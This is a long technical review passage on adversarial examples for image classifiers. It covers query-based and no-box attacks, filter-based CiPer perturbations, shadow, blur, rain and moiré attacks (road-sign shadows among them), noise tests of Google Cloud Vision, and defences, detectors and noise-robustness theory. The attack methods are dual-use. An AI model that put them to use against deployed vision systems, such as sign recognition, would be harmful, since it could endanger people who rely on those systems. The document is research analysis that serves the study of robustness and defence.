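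Ilyas and colleagues proved that this method is close to the best possible if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. They then improved on it by using two properties of the gradient. First, it changes little from one step to the next (the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.9), so the attacker can keep the old estimate and correct it. Second, neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole tile of pixels. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, for example, reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of 36.

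They tested the methods on Inception-V3 with 10,000 ImageNet pictures and at most 10,000 queries for each.

| Method | Average queries, L-infinity limit | Failures, L-infinity limit | Average queries, L2 limit | Failures, L2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| With the previous estimate | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| With the previous estimate and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

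The query averages count only successful attacks, so the averages for the better methods also include images on which the plain method failed. On the images where the plain method succeeded under the L-infinity limit, the full method needed 703 queries on average.

Using tiles replaces some knowledge of the classifier with knowledge of pictures in general. CiPer relies entirely on the picture and never checks whether its direction raises or lowers the loss. Two queries per picture would be enough to choose the better sign.

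### Searching with less information

Some query-based attacks do not estimate a gradient. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's 2017 attack, for instance, is a greedy search that changes selected pixels.

If the service returns only a label, a small change to the picture usually leaves that label the same, so the slope formula is useless. Opt-Attack, from 2018, replaces the loss with the distance the picture must move in a chosen direction before the label changes. It finds this distance with a coarse search, then narrows the interval by repeated halving. Ten halvings reduce the uncertainty by a factor of about 1,000. The distance varies smoothly with the direction, so the attack can adjust the direction to minimise it.

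Bhambri and colleagues describe a targeted attack that works backwards against a service that reveals scores for only its top few classes. The attacker starts with a picture of the class they want and gradually changes it towards the picture they want to disguise, keeping the wanted class among the visible ones at each stage. In the team's tests on Inception-V3, the success rate was at least 90% with limited queries, with partial scores and with labels alone.

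Queries take time, and *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* notes that repeatedly sending nearly identical pictures may also arouse suspicion. Once an attacker has fixed CiPer's settings, the target receives only one picture.

### The families on the same pictures

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the networks, images and limits differ. The hybrid-image study allows a comparison because it tested several families of attack on the same 10,000 ImageNet images and ten networks, with a limit of 16 levels.

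Iterated gradient attacks fooled the substitute, the network they were computed on, more than 99% of the time. The same pictures fooled the other nine networks at average rates of 29% to 89%, depending on the algorithm and the substitute. The drawn circles, which need no substitute, averaged 88.7% across all ten networks. The best transfer attack, which used ResNet-152 as its substitute, averaged 88.8% on the other nine networks, the same as the circles on those nine.

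However, the circles depended on the targets more than the term "no-box" implies. The researchers chose the shape, the number of repeats and the density of the lines after measuring success on the same ten networks. With one large set of circles instead of a six-by-six grid, the average success rate was 65%. An attacker who had to choose without such tests might have done much worse than 88.7%, though probably still well.

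A test on other tasks avoids some of this problem. Nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft misclassified an average of 39% of the altered pictures, with a limit of 10 levels and the pattern's default settings. That figure appears to include pictures the classifiers got wrong even before they were altered.

In the same study, adding the circles to the original photographs gave a success rate of 84.7%, and weakening the photographs' own detail first raised it to 88.7%, so the circles accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. Since CiPer-S with a smoothing filter only weakens detail, this is further evidence that it would be a weak attack on large photographs. Detail from other photographs was also much less effective than the circles, with average success rates of 26% to 39% for the four pictures tested.

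| Family | What the attacker needs | Queries per picture | Control of the wrong label | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The target's parameters | None | Yes | Over 99% success, 16 levels |
| Transfer | A similar classifier | None | Possible, less reliable | 29% to 89% success, 16 levels |
| Query, with scores | The target's answers | About 1,100 to 2,900 on average in Ilyas and colleagues | Yes | 66% to 95% success within 10,000 queries |
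| Drawn pattern | No access, but a well-chosen pattern | None | No direct control | 88.7% success, 16 levels |
| CiPer | The picture | None, if the settings are fixed | No | 23% relative drop, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 |

The attacker can't control which wrong label the model gives, but the labels aren't random. Of the pictures ResNet-152 got wrong after the circle attack, it labelled 76% as "shower curtain", a class whose pictures often contain similar repeated shapes. An attacker could exploit such a bias but would first have to discover it.

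Warnecke and Rieck's learned filter is partly a gradient attack, because the optimiser uses gradients to train its 27 weights. Earlier attacks trained whole networks of 3.4 million to 234 million parameters to produce perturbations. Warnecke and Rieck also give a formula for training a filter towards a chosen label, but report only untargeted results. They accept that a simple filter cannot match elaborate optimisation and present theirs as a lower bound on what an untargeted attack can achieve.

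### Searching over blur, light and weather

An attacker can also use gradients or queries to choose among changes that look like ordinary degradation. The attacker adjusts the settings of a simulated process, such as the direction of motion blur or the position of a shadow, instead of setting thousands of pixel values separately. This makes the search smaller and the result more plausible, but it excludes most of the perturbations that PGD could find.

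In *Watch Out! Motion Is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues simulated a moving object in front of a moving background. Their attack uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the blur at each pixel and how far the object and background move. The blurred pictures fooled ImageNet classifiers, and motion-deblurring software was less effective against this attack than against other blur attacks. Warnecke and Rieck group it with CiPer because both apply filters, but CiPer's filter does not depend on the classifier.

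Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Can Be Dangerous*, cast a simulated shadow on pictures of road signs. Their search needs only the classifier's outputs. It tries a group of shadows, moves the group towards the most harmful ones and repeats. It succeeded 98% of the time on a collection of American signs and 90% of the time on a collection of German signs.

*AdvRain* (2023), by Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, imitates raindrops on the lens by blurring small round areas. A random search finds harmful positions for the drops by checking the classifier's response. With 20 drops, VGG-19's accuracy on ImageNet reportedly fell by more than 45%.

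Moiré patterns are the coloured bands that appear in photographs of a screen because the grids of the screen and the camera sensor do not line up. Niu, Guo and Wang simulated these patterns in *Moiré Attack* (2021) and optimised them against a known classifier. With pixel changes limited to 4 levels, the attack succeeded every time when any wrong label counted, and 97% of the time when the classifier had to output a chosen label. These figures are typical of an attack with full access to the target, even though the patterns look natural.

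Procedural noise comes from computer graphics, where short formulas generate textures such as clouds or marble. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019), Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues varied the few numbers in such a formula. They fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to pick the next numbers to try. Successful attacks needed fewer than ten queries on average, and a single pattern could fool a network on up to 90% of the pictures. The patterns are regular and repetitive, like the drawn circles, which may be why so few queries were enough.

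*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) describes a gradient-based attack that accounts for the camera's software. This software changes any pattern in the incoming light before the classifier receives the picture, and it may weaken or strengthen a perturbation. The researchers trained a network to imitate the software so that they could compute gradients through it. They then optimised perturbations to fool a classifier when the picture came through one camera's processing but not another's, with a 92% success rate for the chosen processor. CiPer avoids having its perturbations changed by the camera's software only because it alters the finished image file.

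### Google's Cloud Vision service

*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) reports a well-known case of ordinary noise fooling a commercial classifier. On 7 April 2017, the researchers used the service's public demonstration website to test images with added impulse noise, which sets a random share of pixel values to 0 or 255 with equal probability.

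Hosseini and colleagues began with noise in 5% of the values and added another 5% at a time until all the labels were unrelated to the original ones. This is a stricter test than requiring only the top label to change. For 100 ImageNet pictures, the attack succeeded at an average noise density of 14.25%, and 35% was enough for every picture. For 40 pictures of faces, the service stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8%. They report similar results for Gaussian noise but give no figures.

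The perturbations were very large. When a value changes to 0 or 255 at random, its expected squared change is at least a quarter of the squared range. Noise in 14.25% of the values therefore gives an MSE of at least 0.036 and a PSNR of at most about 14.5 dB. That MSE is more than 30 times that of an image at 30 dB. People could still recognise the objects, but they would easily see the noise.

The procedure was also a simple query-based attack, because the researchers raised the noise until the service's answers changed. They raised it in steps of 5% and succeeded at an average of 14.25%, so each success took just under three noisy pictures on average, plus one query for the original. That is very few queries, and the researchers searched only over the amount of noise, leaving its pattern to chance.

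*Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that the service had become more robust to perturbations, but that rotating a picture could still change its labels. The hybrid-image study later tested the service on photographs altered with the circle pattern, with a limit of 16 levels and no preliminary queries. For a picture of a fish, the top five labels changed from terms such as "Fish" and "Fin" to terms such as "Reptile" and "Turtle". The paper shows individual examples but gives no success rate, so readers can't tell from it how often a single altered picture would have fooled the service. None of these tests covers the version that Google runs in 2026.

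## Do defences against adversarial examples stop filter perturbations?

Defences against adversarial examples usually clean the picture before classification, retrain the classifier, or try to detect and reject altered pictures. In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues tested cleaning and retraining against CiPer. They cleaned pictures with wavelet denoising, bilateral filtering, total variation minimisation and Defense-GAN, and retrained networks on pictures from CiPer or from gradient-based attacks.

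Wavelet denoising usually lowered accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, for example, the custom network's accuracy was 67.8% after the residual of an average filter was subtracted from the images, and denoising the attacked images reduced it to 61.7%.

### Blurring a picture twice

Denoising fails against filter perturbations because CiPer-S with a smoothing filter is a kind of denoising. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (Ratzlaff and Li, 2018) compares its defence with an earlier one that used a 3×3 average filter. On a clean picture, the earlier defence has the same effect as CiPer-S with the same filter at full strength (φ = 1).

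The six-pixel row from earlier shows what happens when a defender smooths or sharpens an attacked picture. The attacks use a three-pixel mean and φ = 0.5. The last column compares each result with the original row.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| CiPer-S | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 24.8 dB |
| CiPer-S, then three-pixel mean | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.8 | 18.6 dB |
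| CiPer-S, then sharpening | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 34.3 dB |
| CiPer-P | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 24.8 dB |
| CiPer-P, then mild blur | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 43.9 dB |

Smoothing the row after CiPer-S moves it further from the original, but a mild blur, which mixes two parts of each pixel with one part of its local mean, almost completely reverses CiPer-P. So the same kind of defence can help against one form of the attack and make the other worse.

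Sharpening does much better against CiPer-S. With this filter and φ below 0.75, the attack weakens fine detail without erasing any of it, so a defender who knew the filter and φ could in principle restore the picture. At φ = 0.5, however, the defender would have to triple the strength of the finest remaining detail, which would also triple any rounding errors at that scale. A defender who didn't know the sign would risk sharpening a picture that CiPer-P had already sharpened.

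Wavelet denoising has a further problem. It deletes details below a threshold, so it can remove texture that the attack has only weakened. In the row that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, the detail is half the difference between neighbours, or 0.1. A Haar filter that deletes details smaller than 0.05 leaves this row unchanged. CiPer-S at φ = 0.5 shrinks the detail to 0.033, and the filter then sets the whole row to 0.5.

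### Why the same defences work against gradient-based attacks

A bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels but gives less weight to those whose brightness differs. For a neighbour at distance d whose brightness differs by Δ, the weight is

exp(−d²/2σₛ²) × exp(−Δ²/2σᵣ²)

where σₛ and σᵣ set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with difference in brightness. Sharp edges survive because the pixels on the other side hardly count.

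CiPer-S weakens this protection. Suppose σᵣ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example row, the brightness step of 0.6 at the edge reduces the weight of the pixel across it to 6% of what it would be without the step. The attack shrinks the step to 0.4, which raises this figure to 28%. The bilateral filter therefore blurs the attacked edge more than it would blur the original.

Ratzlaff and Li's filter worked very well against PGD. They trained a small network to choose the filter's settings for each picture and put the filter in front of Inception-V3.

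| Pictures | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| FGSM | 30.1% | 71.0% |
| PGD | 0.2% | 71.6% |
| L-BFGS, an older optimised attack | 0.0% | 64.2% |

With the filter in place, accuracy was almost the same on PGD images as on clean ones. The filter removed nearly all of the attack's effect, and most of the remaining drop in accuracy came from the filter itself.

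This contrast with CiPer probably depends more on how each perturbation is arranged than on its size. Smoothing disturbs the pattern of small increases and decreases that makes a PGD perturbation harmful, while leaving the objects recognisable. CiPer-S with a smoothing filter does harm at least partly by removing detail, which more smoothing can't restore.

Total variation minimisation has a similar weakness. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) drop half of the pixel values at random and look for a picture with low total variation that fits the rest. Total variation is roughly the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The original row and the CiPer-S row both have a total variation of 0.6, so the method does not favour the sharp edge over the blurred one. The dark and light lines beside the edge raise the CiPer-P row's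 total variation to 1.0, so the method would tend to remove them.

Guo and colleagues expected adversarial perturbations to be "small and localized". Their main comparisons used perturbations whose L2 norm was 6% of the picture's norm. If the picture's root-mean-square value is 0.5, the PSNR is about 30 dB, so the perturbation is not especially small. But all four of their attacks used the classifier's gradient, so their results are only weak evidence about perturbations made by blurring.

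Of these cleaning methods, only Defense-GAN could supply detail the attacked picture no longer contains. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a generator, a network that produces pictures, on unperturbed examples. The defence looks for a generator output close to the picture it receives and passes that output to the classifier. If the generator produces only sharp pictures, the output may be sharp even when the input is blurred. But the added detail would come from the generator's training and could belong to the wrong object.

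Samangouei and colleagues argue that their method can defend against any attack because it assumes nothing about how the attacker made the perturbation. CiPer is a reasonable test of that claim. If the defence fails, though, the cause could be either that the generator reproduces the blur or that it can't closely match even the clean picture.

### The cost of a defence on clean pictures

Cleaning can reduce accuracy on unattacked pictures. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) calls this the biggest obstacle for most defences of this type. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures cleaned with total variation minimisation, but it still classified only 66.3% of unattacked ImageNet pictures correctly after the same cleaning, about ten percentage points below an ordinary ResNet-50.

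Defences that clean a picture before it is classified work much better when the classifier has been trained on cleaned pictures. Without that training, ResNet-50 correctly classified only 30% to 40% of the attacked pictures after total variation minimisation or image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean photographs. After such training, quilting stopped 80% to 90% of the attacks when the attacker had no access to the retrained network. A denoiser is therefore at a disadvantage if the classifier was not trained on denoised pictures.

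This makes the custom network's fall from 67.8% to 61.7% after denoising hard to interpret without its accuracy on denoised clean pictures. Suppose the same denoising lowered its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 88.5% to 82.4%. Denoising would then lower accuracy by 6.1 points with or without the attack, and CiPer would still lower it by 20.7 points. If denoising instead lowered clean accuracy to 70%, CiPer would lower accuracy by only 8.3 points after denoising. The defence would then have removed most of the attack's effect, but made the classifier much less accurate on clean pictures.

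The small size of CIFAR-10 images probably also worsens the defence's results. Ratzlaff and Li suggest that the images' indistinct edges may have hurt their defence, and that bilateral filtering constrains an attacker more on large photographs.

Even a successful cleaning test can overstate security if the attacks weren't designed with the filter in mind, as in the table above. Ratzlaff and Li also tested attackers who computed the gradient through a bilateral filter built into the network. FGSM then fooled Inception-V3 on 30% of pictures at the smallest strength tested, compared with 73% without the filter. At ten times that strength, it fooled the network almost every time with or without the filter.

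CiPer cannot adapt in this way, but an attacker who knows that the target smooths its input can choose CiPer-S or increase φ, so a defence that stops the attack at one setting may fail at another.

### Retraining the classifier

Retraining avoids the need to restore lost detail, since the network can learn to rely on features that survive the attack. A network trained on CiPer-S pictures with their correct labels might, for example, pay more attention to broad shapes. Generating these pictures takes little computation, and Warnecke and Rieck suggest that fast filter attacks might help extend adversarial training, in which the training set includes attacked pictures.

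This defence was trained and tested on the same filter, sign and φ, which is the easiest case for it because an attacker can change all three. A harder test would be to train on average-filter residuals, for example, and attack with median or Laplace residuals.

Training a network against one gradient-based attack doesn't always protect it against another. Ratzlaff and Li trained a network with a built-in bilateral filter on MNIST digits attacked with FGSM. It classified 98.1% of FGSM digits correctly but only 36.4% of PGD digits. When they trained it on digits attacked with PGD, the stronger attack, it classified 95.5% of FGSM digits and 98.0% of PGD digits correctly. A network retrained on gradient-based adversarial images may therefore still fail on blurred ones, so its resistance to blur needs a separate test.

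### Can a detector recognise the altered pictures?

The 2022 detection study by Agarwal and colleagues covered more than the filter attack. The team started with 3,000 clean photographs from ImageNet's validation set and collected 3,000 adversarial pictures of each of eight kinds:

- FGSM, PGD and DeepFool pictures, which the team called artificial;
- ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies, and ImageNet-A-Plus, which contains cropped versions with less background clutter, both of which it called natural;
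- pictures with a filter residual added or subtracted, and pictures with altered colours, which it called semantic.

The filter attack uses the same procedure as CiPer, but the study credits it to a different 2020 paper by the same group and lists a Gaussian filter as one example.

Each detector was an existing image classifier with new final layers. The team kept its early layers fixed, trained the rest on half of the pictures to output "clean" or "adversarial", and tested the detector on the other half. They did this with five networks: VGG16, DenseNet121, MobileNet, InceptionV3 and Xception.

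They measured detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of adversarial pictures caught against the share of clean pictures wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial picture higher than a random clean one. For example, if three adversarial pictures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the adversarial picture scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is about 78%. Random scores give 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

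A detector with an AUC of 80% can still miss most adversarial pictures. If its scores for clean and adversarial pictures follow bell curves of equal width, and it wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures, it catches only about 13% of adversarial ones.

Detectors trained and tested on pictures from the same attack recognised filter residuals almost perfectly and did worst on DeepFool. Detection was less reliable when the training and test pictures came from different attacks. The table gives the AUC in per cent, averaged over the five networks.

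| Trained on | Tested on ImageNet-A | Tested on PGD | Tested on added residuals | Tested on subtracted residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | | 54.2 | 69.7 | 66.2 |
| PGD | 68.9 | | 82.0 | 77.1 |
| Added residuals | 74.7 | 63.3 | | 71.7 |
| Subtracted residuals | 76.2 | 63.3 | 73.1 | |

The averages for added and subtracted residuals combine very different results from different networks. DenseNet121 detectors trained on one sign scored 92% and 94% on the other, while the Xception detectors scored 47% and 40%. A score below 50% means the detector tended to rate altered pictures as cleaner than unaltered ones. This could happen if it had learned to detect unusually strong fine detail, which sharpening produces and blur removes.

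### Do natural examples resemble filter-based ones?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that natural adversarial examples are closer to semantic ones, including filter residuals, than to artificial ones. They note that detectors trained on ImageNet-A did better on semantic examples than on gradient-based ones. These detectors scored 70% and 66% on filter residuals but only 54% on PGD.

However, this compares test sets of different difficulty. PGD pictures may be harder to detect for any detector that was not trained on a gradient-based attack. Comparing detectors on the same test pictures avoids this problem. On ImageNet-A, the detectors trained on filter residuals scored six or seven points higher on average than those trained on PGD. This favours the team's conclusion, although with Xception the PGD detector did best of the three.

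The filter residuals look closer to the gradient-based pictures than to ImageNet-A. With VGG16, the detector trained on PGD scored 79% on added residuals and 80% on subtracted ones, compared with 71% and 62% for the detector trained on ImageNet-A. PGD training also gave better results with the other four networks, for both signs. Each test used 1,500 pictures of each kind, so sampling error in these scores is about one point. On average, PGD training even worked better than training on filter residuals of the opposite sign.

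These results are compatible if filter-based examples fall between natural and gradient-based ones, but closer to the gradient-based ones. Natural examples would then resemble filter-based ones slightly more than gradient-based ones, and the study would give no good reason to class CiPer with natural errors.

### Detecting the dataset instead of the attack

Comparisons that involve ImageNet-A have a more basic problem. Its photographs contain no added perturbation for a detector to find. They also come from a different collection than the clean pictures, which are from ImageNet, so the detector may learn to tell the two collections apart.

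Networks are very good at identifying which dataset a picture came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Liu and He trained networks to do this with several large datasets. Even AlexNet was right 77.8% of the time on one such task. On a task with three datasets, a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%.

Networks can identify which dataset a picture came from using clues other than its subject. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that the three datasets differ in the original size of their pictures, and that traces of the original size remain after every picture is resized to 224 by 224 pixels. When they gave the trained networks artificial textures with no recognisable content, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100 by 100 pixel textures to DataComp, the dataset in which that size is most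 common.

In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each picture, enlarged it again and took the difference between this copy and the original. Apart from its sign, this difference is a filter residual like CiPer's, with resizing as the filter. Networks trained only on these residuals identified the dataset 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% for networks trained on the pictures themselves and 33% for guessing. A filter residual can therefore contain strong traces of a picture's processing history, and adding or subtracting it changes the strength of those traces. An ImageNet-A detector might flag filtered photographs because of this change, without having learned anything about what makes a picture adversarial.

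Saleknia and Sabokrou did not test ImageNet-A, so their results show that the risk exists but not that it affected the 2022 detectors. The high AUC for transfer between ImageNet-A and ImageNet-A-Plus (91% to 98%) is also to be expected, because both sets were built from the same collection.

The risk is smaller for PGD and the filter attack because both started from ImageNet photographs. Differences in how the team resized or saved the altered files could still matter. But if resizing or saving had left the same trace in all altered files, the PGD detector should also have recognised DeepFool pictures, and it scored only about 60% on them in four of the five networks.

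A better test for natural examples would take all its photographs from one source and process them identically. The detector would have to separate the photographs a classifier gets wrong from the ones it gets right. If the AUC fell to around 50%, the earlier success must have come mostly from differences between the datasets.

For detectors of filter residuals, the clean set should include photographs that people have sharpened or blurred for ordinary reasons. A detector that can tell CiPer-P's sharpened images from untouched ImageNet pictures might also reject many harmless photographs from phones and editing software.

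## Why do errors in random noise imply nearby adversarial examples?

Measuring a classifier's error rate in random noise, by adding noise to pictures and counting the mistakes, is much easier than finding the smallest perturbation that fools it. Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that the two measurements are closely linked, and that adversarial examples are about as close to clean pictures as one should expect from the error rate in noise.

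Their argument starts from the error set E, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong. They make the usual assumption that noise doesn't change the correct label. In terms of E, the two kinds of robustness are:

corruption robustness = P(x ∉ E), where x is a random corrupted picture

adversarial robustness = P(d(x, E) > ε), where x is a random clean picture

Here d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest point of E. Corruption robustness depends on how much of the noise falls inside E, while adversarial robustness depends on how close E is to clean images. In a space with thousands of dimensions, E can contain a tiny share of the noise and still be very close to clean images.

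Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions of a successful attack. An attack can count as successful if the classifier changes its prediction, gives a wrong label for the altered picture, or gives a label that was wrong for the original. These definitions are nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, but they can differ under heavy noise.

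### The distance to a flat boundary

The calculation is simplest if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes. E is then a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a plane. Let d be the distance from a clean picture to that plane.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value has the same standard deviation in every direction, including the one that leads straight to the plane. The noise therefore moves the picture towards the plane by σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and the classifier makes an error when σZ exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that Z is below t, the error rate is

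μ = P(Z > d/σ) = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, n, but the length of the noise does, since it is about σ√n. In three dimensions, a typical noisy point is only 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, it is 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the nearest error. The noise has a PSNR of 20 dB, while the smallest successful perturbation has a PSNR of 47.5 dB and typically changes each pixel value by about one step out of 255.

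The gap arises because nearly all of the noise's length lies in directions parallel to the plane, and only movement perpendicular to the plane can change the label.

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error | Noise length relative to this distance, CIFAR-10 | The same, 224 × 224 colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 | 126 |
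| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 | 82 |

Reducing the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. A change of that length can be almost invisible on an ImageNet photograph.

The earlier paper *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) measured the gap differently, by moving in a random direction until the label changed. For a flat boundary, the distance required is about √n times the shortest one, or 55 times on CIFAR-10. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) had already found a gap proportional to √n for linear classifiers. The factor in the 1% example is 24 instead of 55 because it describes the rare noise samples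 that go 2.33 times as far towards the plane as usual.

The 2016 analysis also covers an attacker who can search for the best perturbation, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The shortest successful perturbation is then about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one overall, so searching 1% of the dimensions reduces the factor to ten. Fawzi and colleagues proved this for boundaries with little curvature and tested it on four combinations of network and dataset, including VGG-19 on ImageNet. When the subspace had 1% of the dimensions, the average length was within 10% of the prediction for all four.

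### Measurements on trained networks

Neural networks do not have flat decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the linear formula still worked. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy pictures on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10.

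For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the linear prediction, d = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. These distances are upper limits because PGD can miss a closer error.

The flat-boundary prediction is less accurate for individual images. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of about 0.25, and a PGD attack aimed at that label found one at 0.19. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. A flat boundary there would make the network misclassify 38% of the noisy copies. The boundary near this closer error may instead be strongly curved, but the paper doesn't report how often noise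 alone produced the label that the second attack found.

In a CIFAR-10 example, the classifier labeled an image "frog" 0.21% of the time under noise of σ = 0.04. The paper gives a predicted distance of 0.081 to the nearest error, although its formula gives 0.115 for these figures. The attack found an error at a distance of 0.159.

Another experiment shows that errors in noise share a direction. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the network misclassified about 1.7% of copies with noise of σ = 0.05, each about 2.8 away from the original. Ford and colleagues averaged many of the misclassified copies and got a picture only 0.33 away, which the network still got wrong. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise that run parallel to the boundary and keeps the shared part that crosses it, much as averaging residuals isolates a camera's fingerprint. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.12, close to the 0.11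 given by the linear formula.

### Why a noise test can miss adversarial examples

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report a result that seems at first to contradict this work. Networks easily fooled by small adversarial perturbations withstood much larger random ones. They trained the networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and used a gradient-based attack to find a small successful perturbation for each picture. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to a set multiple of the adversarial perturbation's length.

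Random perturbations up to five times as long caused at least one misclassification for only 2.6% of the vulnerable test pictures. The share was 41% for perturbations up to ten times as long. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, it was 2.5% at ten times the length.

The half-space model explains why these figures can be low. On CIFAR-10, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the shortest successful perturbation to cause errors 1% of the time. Noise only ten times as long as that perturbation would cross a flat boundary about once in 70 million tries. The 41% is therefore surprising, because it is far too high for a flat boundary at the distance the attack found. The attack may have overestimated that distance. If its perturbations were typically 1.6 times as long as the shortest possible ones, a flat boundary would give about 41%. Curvature in the boundary could also contribute.

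Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples. Suppose a tester adds noise of σ = 0.1 to a picture 1,000 times and sees no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), in which case a flat decision boundary could be only 0.28 from the picture. So although errors in noise are good evidence of nearby adversarial examples, seeing no errors in a short test is weak evidence that there are none.

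More recent measurements suggest that E is more complex than a single half-space. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each picture, they found the direction with the nearest error, then the nearest error at right angles to that direction, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the error grew only slowly. If E were a half-space, only the first direction would reach it, because the others would run parallel to its boundary. Flat boundaries with the nine other classes could account for at most nine directions.

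The linear formula may work anyway because random noise mostly meets the flatter parts of the boundary. In the same study, Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curves much less along random directions than along the directions found by attack. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it farther from the pictures.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The linear formula is only an approximation for neural networks, but a related theorem holds for any classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns noise centred on a picture x₀, with standard deviation σ in every value. If this noise falls in a set E with probability μ, the probability that a noisy picture lies within a distance ε of E is at least

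Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

This lower bound reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For any μ below one half, therefore,

median distance from a noisy picture to E ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

with equality if E is a half-space. Of all error sets with the same error rate in noise, a half-space keeps the typical noisy picture farthest from an error. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy pictures must have an error within 0.23, whatever the shape of the boundary.

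The theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy picture, but not from the clean picture. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 picture and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time. A typical noisy picture is then about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture is 5.71 from one. The evidence for adversarial examples near clean pictures therefore comes from the measurements, which show that real error sets do not look like this.

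Ford and colleagues tested how close five networks came to the bound. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, attacked every copy with 200 steps of PGD and recorded the median distance to an error. The medians were already close to the maximum the bound allows, so a developer could move noisy pictures much farther from an error only by reducing the error rate in noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did reduce it, raising the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies were misclassified.

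Eliminating errors on noisy images is difficult. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. An ordinary network reached 95% on clean test images.

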